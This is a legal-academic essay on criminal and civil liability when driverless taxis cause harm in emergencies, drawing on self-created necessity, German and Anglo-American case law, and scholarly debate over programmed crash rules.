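With a driverless taxi, prosecutors would have to charge the company or someone who worked for it. Suppose they charge the engineer who approved the taxi's speed with recklessly injuring the cyclist. If she had recklessly created the need to swerve, section 3.02(2) would bar her from arguing in her defense that swerving was the best option left. But approving a speed of 40 is hardly a gross departure from reasonable care if that speed is legal and many careful people drive at it. The section is more likely to matter when someone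 knew that a particular taxi was unsafe.

### *Actio libera in causa* and German law

Lawyers use the term *actio libera in causa*, "an action free in its cause", for the idea that someone may be responsible for harm they could no longer prevent if they freely caused their own incapacity. German writers first applied it to people who had made themselves incapable of legal responsibility, for instance by drinking. Later writers extended it to other defences.

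In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2013) gives the example of Decina, who has an epileptic seizure at the wheel. Decina is not responsible for what his car does while he is unconscious. But if he knew that driving without his medication created a substantial risk of a seizure, he was already culpable when he set off. A New Jersey court reasoned similarly in *State v. Gooze* (1951) about a driver with a history of blackouts who killed a pedestrian during one.

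Courts have not always based liability on earlier choices. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, an 1879 Kentucky case, a man claimed that a sleep disorder made him violent when woken. He had fallen asleep in a hotel's public room with a weapon and killed someone who woke him. The court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but it knew of no law that would allow him to be punished if he was unconscious when he killed. Robinson thinks the man could properly have been held liable for reckless homicide because he chose to sleep in a public place with a gun despite knowing about his condition.

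Robinson's example of a sticking accelerator is closer to the case of a machine with a known fault. An experienced mechanic knows that her accelerator could jam fully open and that she would then need at least thirty seconds to slow down. She drives anyway because the road is straight and open. The accelerator jams, and she kills four schoolchildren crossing the road. She could not have avoided them by then, but Robinson would hold her liable for reckless, or at least negligent, homicide because she chose to drive the car.

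Suppose a technician had reported weak brakes on the taxi a week before the crash, and a supervisor read the report but kept the taxi in service. If the brakes contributed to the injury, the supervisor is in much the same position as the mechanic. He knew of the risk and had a week to remove it, so it does not help him that nobody could have stopped the taxi in the final second.

*Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (Schuster, 2023) sets out Germany's separate rules for justification and excuse. Section 34 of the Criminal Code makes an act lawful if it averts a present danger and protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms. Its wording contains no exception for people who caused the danger. Under section 35, the act remains unlawful, but a person is excused if he was trying to save his own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative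 or someone close to him. He can lose this excuse if the law could expect him to accept the danger, "in particular because said offender caused the danger", although the court may then reduce his sentence.

A human taxi driver who swerved to save an unknown pedestrian could not rely on the excuse in section 35. If he had swerved to save his own life, he could lose the excuse because he had been speeding. The supervisor and the engineers were in no danger and had no personal connection with the pedestrian, so they could not rely on section 35 either. They might argue under section 34 that the swerve was lawful, but they could still be liable for having made it necessary. German writers call liability of this kind *actio illicita in causa*, "an action unlawful in its cause", and disagree about whether to accept it.

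### Robinson's proposal

Robinson would let people who cause an emergency keep their defence for the harmful act that follows, but would punish them for causing the emergency, according to their state of mind when they caused it. Under his draft statute, a person commits an offence if he causes the circumstances that justify or excuse the harmful act, and does so with the state of mind that the offence requires. That person may have a defence for the earlier conduct too, for instance if someone forced him to create the danger.

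The swerve therefore remains lawful for the human driver who passed the vans at 60, but he is guilty of recklessly injuring the cyclist if he realised while speeding that he might injure somebody. If he should have realised it but did not, he is guilty at most of a negligent offence. In a very similar example from Robinson, a speeding driver veers into a grocery store to avoid two pedestrians. The driver may be right to veer, but may still be liable for recklessly destroying property.

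Robinson's main reason is that the law should encourage people to choose the lesser harm, even if they caused the emergency. The camper who started the forest fire should still try to save the town. Denying him a defence would also have odd results. If he and a neighbour burned the strip together, only the neighbour would be acting lawfully, and the owner of the land could lawfully stop the camper.

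The incentive may be even more important for autonomous vehicles. A driver in an emergency is unlikely to think about the Model Penal Code, but a company can consult its lawyers before it writes the software. The company has less reason to develop a good emergency response if a court will ignore it whenever the vehicle was going too fast.

Alexander also judges each act separately and thinks the subject presents no theoretical problem. In his example, Alice blows up a dam to flood Ben's farm. The water now threatens a town, so she diverts it onto the farm. She was right to divert it, but is still guilty because she blew up the dam. Alexander would also judge how culpable people are without regard to results, so on his view the supervisor who ignored the brake report was just as culpable on days when nobody stepped out.

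Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, observes that most theorists favour this approach, while the law usually denies a defence to someone who contrived it. He calls the theorists' position "seemingly paradoxical" because people would receive a defence and then be punished for bringing it about.

DeGirolami objects that Robinson is inconsistent. Robinson holds that an act is justified if it prevents a greater harm, whatever the person's past state of mind. Yet he would punish someone who starts a forest fire as a pretext for burning an enemy's land, both for starting the fire and for burning the land. DeGirolami asks why the way an emergency arose should count against people who create one as a pretext but not against others who culpably create one.

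In DeGirolami's example, Jane is stabbed after a night of drinking and Joe, still drunk, drives her to hospital. DeGirolami thinks our judgment of the drive depends partly on whether Joe stabbed her or was blameless. He would presume that people have no necessity defence if they directly caused the emergency by committing a crime intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. They could rebut the presumption with some evidence that, for instance, the harm they prevented was clearly and substantially greater than the harm they caused.

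This objection is reasonable when one person both creates the danger and responds to it. It is much weaker for a driverless taxi, because no human decided to swerve at that moment. The supervisor isn't claiming credit for good driving, and a court can judge what he did about the brakes without first deciding whether to deny the taxi a defence. Robinson's approach therefore works better for cases involving machines than for Joe's case.

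DeGirolami raises another difficulty, which is more serious for the taxi. The conduct that creates an emergency may be lawful in itself, so it is not obvious what crime it amounts to. Robinson answers that a person's state of mind can make ordinary conduct criminal, as when someone possesses tools he intends to use for a burglary. But people at a taxi company rarely intend anyone harm, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody who set a speed or postponed a repair knew it might lead to an injury like the cyclist's, or was grossly careless in not realising it. Robinson admits that jurors may struggle to judge what a person thought about an event before it happened.

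### Choices made by the software and by people

Many choices preceded the taxi's swerve. The software made some of them during the trip, within limits that people had set.

| Earlier choice | Who or what made it | How it could have contributed to the cyclist's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Speed beside the vans | Software, within limits that engineers approved | A slower taxi could have stopped |
| Following distance | Software, using a rule that engineers wrote or a habit it learned | The taxi followed a lorry so closely that it could not see the pedestrian |
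| Route | Route-planning software, using streets that managers approved | The company knew of near misses on this street and had a safer one available |
| Permitted operating conditions | Engineers and managers | The taxi was working in heavy rain, which lengthened its stopping distance |
| Maintenance | Technicians and managers | Nobody inspected the brakes on time |
| Known unrepaired fault | Anyone who knew of it and could have withdrawn the taxi | The supervisor left the weak brakes unrepaired |

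A late request for a human to take over could be another entry.

The last entry creates the most legal risk for an individual, because a written report can prove what that person knew. Speed and following distance are more likely to lead to a civil claim against the company. The choice of route is usually the weakest basis for a claim, since most city streets have parked vehicles and a detour may only expose different people to the same danger.

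Permitted operating conditions are especially important because setting them means deciding whether the taxi should be there at all. Koopman suggests that Waymo should arguably have avoided school areas entirely, given continuing criticism of its cars for passing stopped school buses. Similarly, a company whose software handles hidden pedestrians badly could keep its taxis away from busy shopping streets until it fixes the problem. If it sends them there anyway, it cannot reasonably blame a crash on how suddenly someone appeared.

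Two earlier faults can also combine. Suppose the weak brakes slow the taxi at only 5 m/s² instead of 7. At 35 km/h it then needs about 12.4 metres to stop, so slowing to 35 alone would not have saved the cyclist. At 40 km/h with good brakes it needs about 12.2 metres, so repairing the brakes alone would not have saved him. He would have escaped injury only if the company had done both.

This should not matter much in a civil claim, because the company is responsible for both the speed and the brakes. The cyclist can compare the taxi with one that was slower and in good repair. In a criminal trial, however, the engineer could argue that her choice of speed made no difference because the brakes were weak, and the supervisor could argue that the repair would have made no difference at that speed. Courts often reject such arguments when each fault was enough by itself to cause the harm, since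 otherwise neither person would be responsible. The prosecutor would still have to prove each person's state of mind, and the engineer may not have known about the brakes.

### Whether a learned driving policy can be negligent

The table assumes that engineers approved the taxi's speed, but perhaps nobody chose 40 km/h. In some systems, the software that decides how the car moves, called the driving policy, learns from recorded driving or simulation. It might pass vans at 40 km/h because most drivers in its training data did.

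Such a policy can be negligent only in a limited sense. In a civil claim, a court that treats the computer as a driver can find that it drove carelessly. For criminal negligence, the accused must be a person or company that should have noticed the risk, so prosecutors would have to look for fault in how people trained, tested or released the policy.

That fault is easier to identify because these emergencies are rare. Suppose again that someone steps out once in every ten million passes. If a policy learns from one million recorded passes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the data contain no such event. The policy may have learned nothing about slowing down in case someone is hidden from view. Engineers can predict this gap without knowing exactly what the policy has learned, and they can fill it with simulated pedestrians.

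If a company tests its driving policy and sees that it passes vans at 40, releasing it is a human decision to accept that speed. If the company never tests the policy, its ignorance is a poor excuse. Robinson describes a police officer with bad eyesight who leaves his glasses at home and shoots someone he wrongly believes is holding a gun. The officer's mistake may have been honest, but Robinson would ask whether he knew, when he left his glasses behind, that he might make such an error. Prosecutors could similarly ask whether a company knew the policy might cause harm when it released it without checking how it behaved around hidden pedestrians.

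### How far back liability should reach

One can always find an earlier cause. The cyclist would not have been hurt if the company had never started a taxi service, or if an engineer had chosen a different brake supplier three years before.

Robinson's discussion of addiction suggests one limit in criminal law. A person who commits a crime while intoxicated may have become addicted years earlier, and Robinson thinks it very unlikely that the person foresaw the crime at that time, since it depended on a long series of later events. The same is true of most early engineering decisions. The engineer who chose the brakes probably did not foresee that they would weaken, that a supervisor would ignore a report about them, and that this would injure a cyclist.

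Criminal liability should therefore usually begin with the first person who knew of the particular danger, or was grossly careless in missing it, and could have done something about it. In this case that is probably the supervisor. His decision does not necessarily clear everyone before him. If the engineers had known that the brakes tended to weaken and had told nobody, they would have been at fault first.

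Civil liability can reasonably reach further back, because it exists to compensate the cyclist, who does not have to show that any particular employee deserves punishment. For each earlier choice, a court could ask whether a careful company would have foreseen that it made such an emergency more likely, and whether a better choice would probably have spared him. The speed beside the vans may well meet this test. The decision to serve the street meets it more easily if the company already had reports of near misses there. The decision to start a driverless taxi service does not meet it unless the company knew that its software could not cope with people stepping out from behind parked vehicles.

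## Necessity as a defence for choosing one harm over another

Someone may be liable for how an autonomous vehicle responds to an emergency, even if nobody was at fault beforehand. Suppose a driverless taxi is passing a street parade at a careful speed when a crowd barrier collapses and five spectators fall into its lane. If it brakes, it will still hit and kill all five. If it swerves onto the opposite pavement, it will miss them but kill a man walking there. The company has programmed its taxis to choose the option that kills fewer people, so the taxi swerves.

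Prosecutors charge the engineer who approved this rule with unlawfully killing the man. She can't easily call his death an accident, because she knew the rule would kill somebody if a taxi ever applied it. Her best defence is necessity, since the swerve caused one death to prevent five.

### The elements of the defence

An American defendant who pleads necessity usually has to show that the danger was imminent. A court should look for imminent danger at the moment the taxi swerved, because it swerved only when five people were about to die. The engineer approved the rule months before the parade, when nobody was in danger, just as someone who installs sprinklers in a block of flats acts long before any fire. The water ruins a neighbour's furniture only once a fire has started.

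The defendant must also have had no lawful alternative. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), several prisoners had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., and stayed away for between one month and three and a half months. They claimed they had fled fires, beatings and threats. The Supreme Court held that necessity fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative to breaking the law. Even if the prisoners had to leave the jail, the defence failed because they had no evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the danger had passed.

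Braking would not have saved the five spectators, so it was not an alternative in this sense. Prosecutors would look for an option that killed nobody, such as scraping along a wall to lose speed. They might also argue that the taxi should have approached the parade more slowly, which would raise the separate question of self-created necessity.

Finally, the harm avoided must be greater than the harm caused. Under section 3.02(1) of the Model Penal Code, the comparison is with the harm that the law defining the offence is meant to prevent, and the defendant must also believe that the act is necessary. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already dealt with the situation or plainly meant to exclude the defence. A statute on how driverless cars must behave in emergencies could therefore override the engineer's own weighing of harms.

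The Code's drafters thought that the number of lives at stake could matter. Their commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike, flooding a farm and killing its residents, because this is the only way to save a town. On that reasoning, the engineer has a good defence. Schuster also notes that American criminal law does not seem to rule out weighing lives from the outset. But some states have narrowed the Code's wording. Kentucky, for example, excludes intentional homicide from the defence.

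### *Dudley and Stephens* and the conjoined twins

English law has been much more reluctant to let anyone choose between lives. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), three men and a cabin boy were adrift in an open boat after their yacht sank. After nearly three weeks with very little food, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the boy, who was ill, and the men ate him. A ship rescued the three men a few days later. The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder and sentenced them to death, but they served only six months in prison.

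Lord Coleridge accepted that the men would probably have starved if they had not killed the boy, but he rejected their defence of necessity. He asked how anyone could compare the value of lives. He also feared that the defence would let whoever benefits from a killing decide that it was necessary. He saw no reason to kill the boy, "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting", rather than one of the men.

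Coleridge's concern about self-interest hardly applies to the engineer, because she gained nothing from the man's death and her rule counted people without singling out the weak. It would apply to a company that programmed its taxis to protect paying passengers at the expense of pedestrians. His refusal to compare lives is a more serious problem for her, because her rule depends on comparing them.

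More than a century later, the Court of Appeal made a narrow exception in *Re A* (2001), allowing doctors to separate conjoined twins although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Both twins would probably have died within months without the operation, which gave the stronger twin at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The judges gave different reasons, and Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity.

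Brooke distinguished the case from *Dudley and Stephens* because nobody had to select a victim. The weaker twin was going to die anyway, and her dependence on her sister's body was killing them both. He compared her to people aboard an out-of-control aircraft that is running out of fuel and heading for a town. They are already "destined to die", so bringing the aircraft down on waste ground would only hasten their deaths.

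This reasoning does not help the engineer much, because the man on the pavement would have lived if the taxi had braked. It would help her if, for instance, the braking taxi would have gone on to knock scaffolding down on him. He would then have died whatever the taxi did, and swerving would have saved the other five.

### German law and the hijacked aircraft

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code gives the engineer little help because it requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the one harmed. In a 1951 example by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, a runaway freight train is heading for a crowded passenger train. A switchman diverts it onto a siding, where it kills a few track workers. Schuster explains that the switchman acts unlawfully under German law, however many passengers he saves, though he would be justified in diverting the train into a herd of sheep.

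Schuster gives several reasons for this result. All lives rank equally and cannot be added together. Actively killing someone is worse than failing to save someone else. The workers were also safe on their siding, while the passengers had only a chance of rescue. If the law ignored these points, it might require a healthy person to give up his organs, and his life, to save five patients.

The German Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had authorised the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft that terrorists meant to use as a weapon. The court struck down this power because killing the innocent people on board would violate their right to life and human dignity, though it did not apply this reasoning to the hijackers.

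The passengers would probably have died anyway when the aircraft hit its target, so their position was close to that of the weaker twin. An argument that Brooke accepted in London would therefore meet strong resistance in Germany. However, the court was reviewing a statute that allowed the state to kill, and it expressly left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who fired without authority. Even so, Schuster reports that most German criminal law scholars treat the ruling as decisive for section 34.

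On the usual German view, the engineer's rule was therefore unlawful, because the man on the pavement, like the track workers, was not already in danger, and five lives do not outweigh his.

### Why an excuse cannot cover a programmed choice

In 2016 German television showed a play about a fighter pilot who shoots down a hijacked airliner to protect a full stadium, and then asked viewers for a verdict. According to Schuster, 86.9 per cent wanted to acquit him. A court can acquit someone who acted unlawfully if he has an excuse, so these viewers did not necessarily disagree with the Constitutional Court.

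The statutory excuse in section 35 would not help the pilot, because he was saving strangers. Most German scholars would add an unwritten excuse for someone like the switchman, who sacrifices a few strangers to save many, but the courts have hardly used it. After the Second World War, some psychiatrists who had handed over patients to the Nazi killing programme claimed they had done so to save other patients. Courts occasionally spared such doctors punishment between 1945 and 1949, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice has not done so since.

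These excuses depend partly on the pressure of a terrible choice. A bus driver who kills a pedestrian to avoid a fatal crash may have only a second to decide and may die himself if he does nothing. The engineer was under no such pressure. Many German authors therefore conclude that programming the swerve would be both unlawful and culpable, so she could face a manslaughter charge. At least one, Armin Engländer, thinks an excuse might still be possible, but it would need a basis other than panic.

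If the engineer cannot rely on an excuse, she needs a justification. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio points out that the surgeons in *Re A* planned the operation calmly and obtained a court's permission first, so acting deliberately does not rule out necessity as a justification. The engineer's time for reflection therefore defeats her excuse but does not settle whether her rule was right.

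A justification also affects what other people may do. If the swerve was lawful, the man had no right to resist it by force, and a friend with access to the taxi's controls could not lawfully have forced it back towards the five. If the engineer had only an excuse, the man and his friend would have kept their right of self-defence. So a court that found her rule justified would also be deciding that pedestrians must tolerate such swerves from every taxi in the fleet, although they might still be entitled to compensation.

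### Limits drawn from Anglo-American cases

Santoni de Sio uses English and American cases to argue that a car may not simply minimise the number of deaths. One of his reasons is that lives may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. Better sensors and faster computers might make up for a lack of information, but they cannot resolve the difficulty if no objective scale exists, or if each person has a right to life that others may not trade away.

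He also draws on *United States v. Holmes* (1842), in which the crew of an overloaded lifeboat threw 14 passengers into the sea. The judge told the jury that sailors who were not needed to work the boat had no right to sacrifice passengers to save themselves. A robotaxi company has similar duties to its passengers, but it also owes duties to pedestrians, who have no contract with it, so its duty to passengers cannot justify killing people outside the car.

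Santoni de Sio concludes that a car may damage property to save people, but that programming it to hit otherwise uninvolved people seems unacceptable. The taxi at the parade should therefore have braked. He would allow programmed killing only in rare situations like *Re A*, and would want a public authority to set the rule, partly because private companies might abuse the power to decide who dies.

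The case for public control is convincing, but the precedents do not fully support the ban. Dudley, Stephens and the sailors in *Holmes* all killed to save themselves, whereas the engineer had nothing to gain and did not know who would benefit. The court ruled in favour of the doctors in *Re A*, whose position was closer to hers.

Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, objects to Santoni de Sio's method. Santoni de Sio turned to the law because people disagree about the ethics of crashes, and he hoped legal reasoning could help them make progress. But his answer relies on the right to life and the incommensurability of lives, which are among the things they disagree about. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total benefit, has no reason to accept it. This is a good objection to a theory meant to produce moral agreement, but it would matter less to a judge, who has to apply precedents whether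 or not utilitarians accept them.

Keeling proposes a narrower principle that people with different moral views could share. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. He argues that if exactly one outcome is Pareto efficient, programming a car to bring it about is justified, other things being equal.

| Situation | If the taxi brakes | If the taxi swerves | Is exactly one outcome Pareto efficient? |
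|---|---|---|---|
| The parade as described | The five die and the man lives | The five live and the man dies | No, because each option is better for someone |
| Scaffolding would also fall on the man if the taxi braked | All six die | The five live and the man dies | Yes, swerving |

The principle justifies the swerve in the scaffolding case but does not resolve the original parade case. Keeling accepts that it is only a partial solution. The principle also fits *Re A* less neatly than he suggests. The operation deprived the weaker twin of her remaining months of life, so it left her worse off unless those months had no value. The principle works better for car crashes, where someone who would die anyway usually loses only a second or two.

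### Who has to bear the misfortune

The criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila starts from the legal position of each person involved. He asks who must bear the danger if nobody interferes, and whether that person has a right to pass it on to someone else. In his view, criminal law should not try to minimise harm to society as a whole, because society is not a person who suffers the sum of everyone's injuries.

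The basic rule is that people bear their own misfortunes. Someone in danger may shift the harm to whoever is responsible for the danger. They may shift it to an uninvolved person only if this protects a substantially more important interest, because people owe strangers only limited solidarity. For example, a hiker may break into a hut to avoid freezing to death, but may not kill its owner.

Coca-Vila refuses to add up the interests of different people. He argues that saving a thousand swimmers from jellyfish stings could never justify leaving one person to drown. By the same reasoning, each of the five spectators can weigh only her own life against the life of the man on the pavement. These interests are equal, so the taxi must brake and hit the five.

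This conclusion would be stronger if the larger group were at fault. In one of his examples, ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. He thinks the car should hit the young adults. Similarly, if the five spectators had climbed over the barrier for fun, they would have even less right to pass the danger on to the man.

His theory is harder to apply when it is unclear whom the danger threatens first. He imagines a car whose brakes have failed beside an emergency stopping lane where two children are playing. He would allow the car to enter the lane and kill the children to save its single passenger, because the lane is meant for runaway vehicles and anyone in it is already exposed to them. Who must bear the danger therefore depends on how the authorities have arranged the road as well as on where the car is heading.

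If a legislature announced a plan for cars in trouble to steer towards the pavement, pedestrians there might have to bear the danger. The plan could then permit a harm that Coca-Vila refuses to justify by counting lives. He would surely want to treat a pavement differently from an emergency lane, but he would need a reason beyond the existence of a plan.

Sometimes no one has a better claim to safety than anyone else. Suppose the taxi enters an open square without lanes and must hit either a group of five or one person, all of whom are equally exposed. Coca-Vila would let the car choose at random, with equal odds for each side. This would kill three people per emergency on average, while always sparing the larger group would kill one. The random choice treats the two sides equally, but two extra deaths are a lot to accept for equal treatment when nobody has a prior claim to safety.

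### The right to life under the European Convention

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, gives more weight to the number of deaths. He relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which restricts killing by the state and requires the state to take reasonable steps to protect life. He argues that the state must regulate choices like the taxi's because companies and private individuals should not make them.

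The state must justify whichever option it chooses. If it tells taxis to swerve, it is responsible for the man's death. If it forbids them to swerve, it lets five people die whom it could have saved. If it sets no rule, it leaves the decision to manufacturers. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 neither requires nor prohibits a rule that favours the larger group. But he thinks the duty to protect life may well support such a rule, even if the person in the smaller group is almost certain to die, so a state could probably tell the taxi to swerve.

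Kirchmair relies partly on *Finogenov v. Russia*, which arose from the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002. Russian forces pumped gas into the building before storming it, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because the hostages kept a real chance of survival, but condemned the planning of the rescue. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered. The taxi's swerve does not benefit the man on the pavement, so *Finogenov* gives more support to risking people's lives for their own benefit than to sacrificing one person for others.

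His argument is stronger when he distinguishes road traffic from the hijacked aircraft. A missile is meant to destroy the aircraft with everyone in it, whereas a traffic rule usually changes people's chances of injury. The Convention also lacks the express guarantee of human dignity that shaped the German ruling. The Austrian scholar Iris Eisenberger, however, argues that programming a car to kill the smallest number of people would violate Article 2.

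Article 2 binds states, so the engineer could not rely on it alone at her trial and would still need a defence in national law. Kirchmair's argument is more useful to a legislature deciding whether to create one.

### Programming before anyone knows who the victims will be

When the engineer approved the rule, she didn't know that the man would be on the pavement. He could just as easily have been one of the five spectators. Schuster thinks this makes her position very different from the switchman's, and he would allow rules that spare as many people as possible.

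He begins with the distinction between killing someone and failing to save someone. A human driver can leave the steering wheel alone, but an engineer has to give the car some instruction, and telling it to go straight is as much an act as telling it to turn. On a bend, the meaning of "straight ahead" may not even be clear.

Schuster treats the engineer who programs an automated car as someone under conflicting prohibitions, since every instruction she could give might kill someone. He compares her to a person whom a panicking crowd pushes forward until he must step on one of two people lying in front of him. The law cannot demand the impossible, so he commits no crime whichever one he steps on. Unlike him, the engineer could refuse to write the software, but Schuster argues that refusing would gain nothing, because automated cars could save many lives.

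Schuster also argues that nobody has a safe position when the system is programmed. The track workers were already on their siding when the switchman acted, but the engineer's rule covers people who may be anywhere in an emergency. If the rule lowers everyone's risk of dying, it is in the interests of even the person it eventually kills. He compares it to a seat belt, which makes things worse in about 1 per cent of accidents but roughly halves the risk of a fatal injury.

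Suppose a city of one million people has 12 emergencies a year in which a taxi must either brake and kill five people or swerve and kill one. The taxis would kill 60 people a year if they always braked and 12 if they always swerved. Someone equally likely to be in any position would prefer the taxis to swerve, because this cuts her annual risk of dying this way from 60 in a million to 12 in a million.

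But suppose that 100,000 residents always walk alone and the other 900,000 always walk in groups. Then all 12 people killed by swerving are people who walk alone. Their annual risk rises from zero to 120 in a million, while the risk to everyone else falls from about 67 in a million to zero. The rule still saves 48 lives a year, but people who walk alone could fairly say that it endangers them to protect others.

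Schuster could answer that even under this rule, solitary walkers may be safer among automated taxis than they were among human drivers. The walkers could reply that they would be safer still if the taxis always braked. His argument is therefore strongest when people move between positions in ordinary life, as most of us do, and weaker when the same people are usually on the losing side.

He recognises a version of this problem. Passengers benefit most from automated cars, so he considers it unfair for them to pass the remaining risk on to outsiders. He also rejects rules that favour people by age or sex. If a group had caused the danger, he would count that against it, except where young children are involved. He might therefore spare the man on the pavement if the five spectators had recklessly climbed into the road.

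Whether the victims are unknown also depends on the software. Nobody can identify the people affected by a rule for every street in the country, but if a rule sends taxis onto the pavement outside a particular care home, the company can predict who will be there. The more local information a company uses to plan emergency manoeuvres, the more its engineers resemble the switchman.

Oddly, under Schuster's view, a human driver who made the same swerve at the parade would still have acted unlawfully. Schuster accepts this difference because the driver chooses between people already in front of him. His position remains controversial in Germany, so an engineer there would take a serious legal risk by relying on it.

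### Uncertain outcomes and the case for braking

The discussion so far has assumed that we know who will die if the taxi brakes and who will die if it swerves. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that real cars cannot predict this and should brake by default. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher. A simple rule like this might suit a manufacturer, which would have fewer swerves to defend in court, but his technical reasons still deserve attention.

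Current systems cannot always count the people in front of them, for instance when one person blocks the view of another. A swerve may also endanger somebody the sensors have missed, or cause other drivers to react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer would consider evasive action only if the car can predict the results well enough to show that the action reduces harm.

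Suppose braking slows the taxi so much that each of the five spectators has a 10 per cent chance of dying, which makes the expected number of deaths 0.5. If swerving leaves less grip for braking and gives the man a 60 per cent chance of dying, the expected number is 0.6. Braking is then better even for someone who only wants to minimise deaths. But if each of the five had a 40 per cent chance of dying, braking would cause two expected deaths, and swerving would look much better. Braking is therefore a sensible default when the outcomes are uncertain, but it is not always the better choice.

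Hölzer also questions the evidence that the public wants cars to save the larger group. Kirchmair relies partly on surveys that found a strong preference for doing so, and his later book with Norbert Paulo reported that 81.6 per cent of participants in one study kept this preference even when they could choose to treat both sides equally. Hölzer thinks they reversed the figures. On his reading of the study's data, 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent wanted to save more lives. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who made the trolley problem famous, originally thought it was permissible for a bystander to divert the trolley from five people to one, but she abandoned that view about thirty years later.

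Opinion polls would not decide the engineer's trial. If an American court let her defend the swerve by comparing the number of lives at risk, she would need evidence that swerving was the lesser harm, such as tests of how often the taxis miscount people and how well they stay under control on a pavement. If she approved the swerving rule without such tests, prosecutors could argue that she had no good reason to think the swerve was necessary.

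## Who pays when nobody was careless or the choice was justified

If a driverless taxi swerves and breaks a cyclist's leg, a court may decide that the swerve was justified and that nobody had been careless beforehand. Necessity in criminal law determines whether anyone deserves punishment, not who should pay for the cyclist's treatment. Civil courts settled a similar question about damaged property more than a century ago, and some countries have since passed statutes that cover road injuries.

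### Private necessity

In November 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm began. He tied his boat to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the boat ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that Ploof had no claim even if all this was true. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed, because a person in such danger may use someone else's property without trespassing, a rule called private necessity.

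In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided who pays when a crew damages a dock to save their ship, a question that did not arise in Putnam's case because his dock was undamaged. The steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at Duluth in a storm so severe that no tug would come. Her crew kept her tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it wore or broke, while the waves threw her against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such a storm when they moored there. The shipowner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship "at the expense of the dock".

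According to the majority, the owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Justice Lewis, dissenting, thought this made liability depend on whether the crew replaced the ropes, since the owner would have owed nothing if they had used stronger ones from the start. He also thought that someone who contracts to let ships use a dock accepts the risk of storms. His point about the ropes is not decisive, because a crew that leaves a strong rope in place is also choosing to keep the ship there. But it shows how hard it can be to separate deliberate harm from accidental harm. Schuster's argument about programmed cars suggests that the same difficulty arises with a taxi that drives straight on.

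The Vermont judges also cited an older English decision, *Mouse's Case*, in which a ferry carrying 47 passengers was in danger of sinking in a storm and one passenger threw another's casket overboard. The casket's owner received nothing from him, because the court held that each person had to bear their own loss. If the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the owner could have sued the ferryman. The owner was on board, so throwing out the casket helped to save his own life. The dock owner in *Vincent* gained nothing from the ship's survival, and a cyclist gains nothing when a taxi swerves into him to spare someone else.

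### A car that leaves the road

Armando Ruiz was driving in El Paso in 1973 when a truck swerved into his lane. He braked and deliberately turned off the road, lost control on the gravel shoulder, and hit a sign and other property on Roy Forman's premises. The jury found that he had not been careless. In *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas still made him pay for the $270 of damage.

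The judges relied partly on the American Law Institute's rule that a person may enter someone's land to escape serious harm but must pay for any damage. Ruiz replied that his entry was accidental because he had lost control before he reached the property. The court held that, under Texas precedent, his intent to turn the wheel was enough. It contrasted him with a driver who had a heart attack, lost consciousness and owed nothing. *Ruiz* therefore extends liability a little further than *Vincent*, under which a crew that lost control of its ship would not have had to pay.

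German law reaches a similar result by statute. Under section 904 of the *German Civil Code*, owners must tolerate interference with their property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the harm to them, but they can then claim compensation. The section does not specify who owes it, which could matter if a taxi demolished a garden wall to avoid a pedestrian. The American rule quoted in *Ruiz* is clearer because it requires the person who enters the land to pay, even if they entered for someone else's benefit.

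### Whether the principle covers injured people

These rules protect property. If Ruiz had also hit a cyclist standing beside the sign, the cyclist's negligence claim would have failed on the jury's findings, and he would have had trouble showing that Ruiz meant to hit anyone. Forman could then recover the cost of his sign while the cyclist paid his own medical bills. That disparity is a strong argument for extending the principle to injuries, since the law generally protects people's bodies at least as carefully as their belongings.

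One argument against extending private necessity to personal injury is that the doctrine permits a person to use property in return for payment, and nobody should be able to buy permission to injure a stranger. But a duty to pay need not imply permission. A court could require the taxi company to compensate the cyclist and leave the question of whether the swerve was lawful to criminal law.

Another argument is that road users impose risks on each other, so each should accept the accidents that still happen when everyone is careful. This is reasonable between two motorists but less convincing between a robotaxi company and someone on the pavement, who creates almost no risk for the company in return.

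The *Vincent* principle also fits a fleet operator better than it fit Ruiz. Ruiz had only a moment to react, whereas the company could choose its taxis' response in advance. The shipowner saved its own ship, while the taxi saves a pedestrian, but the company also avoids a claim from her and was earning a fare from the trip.

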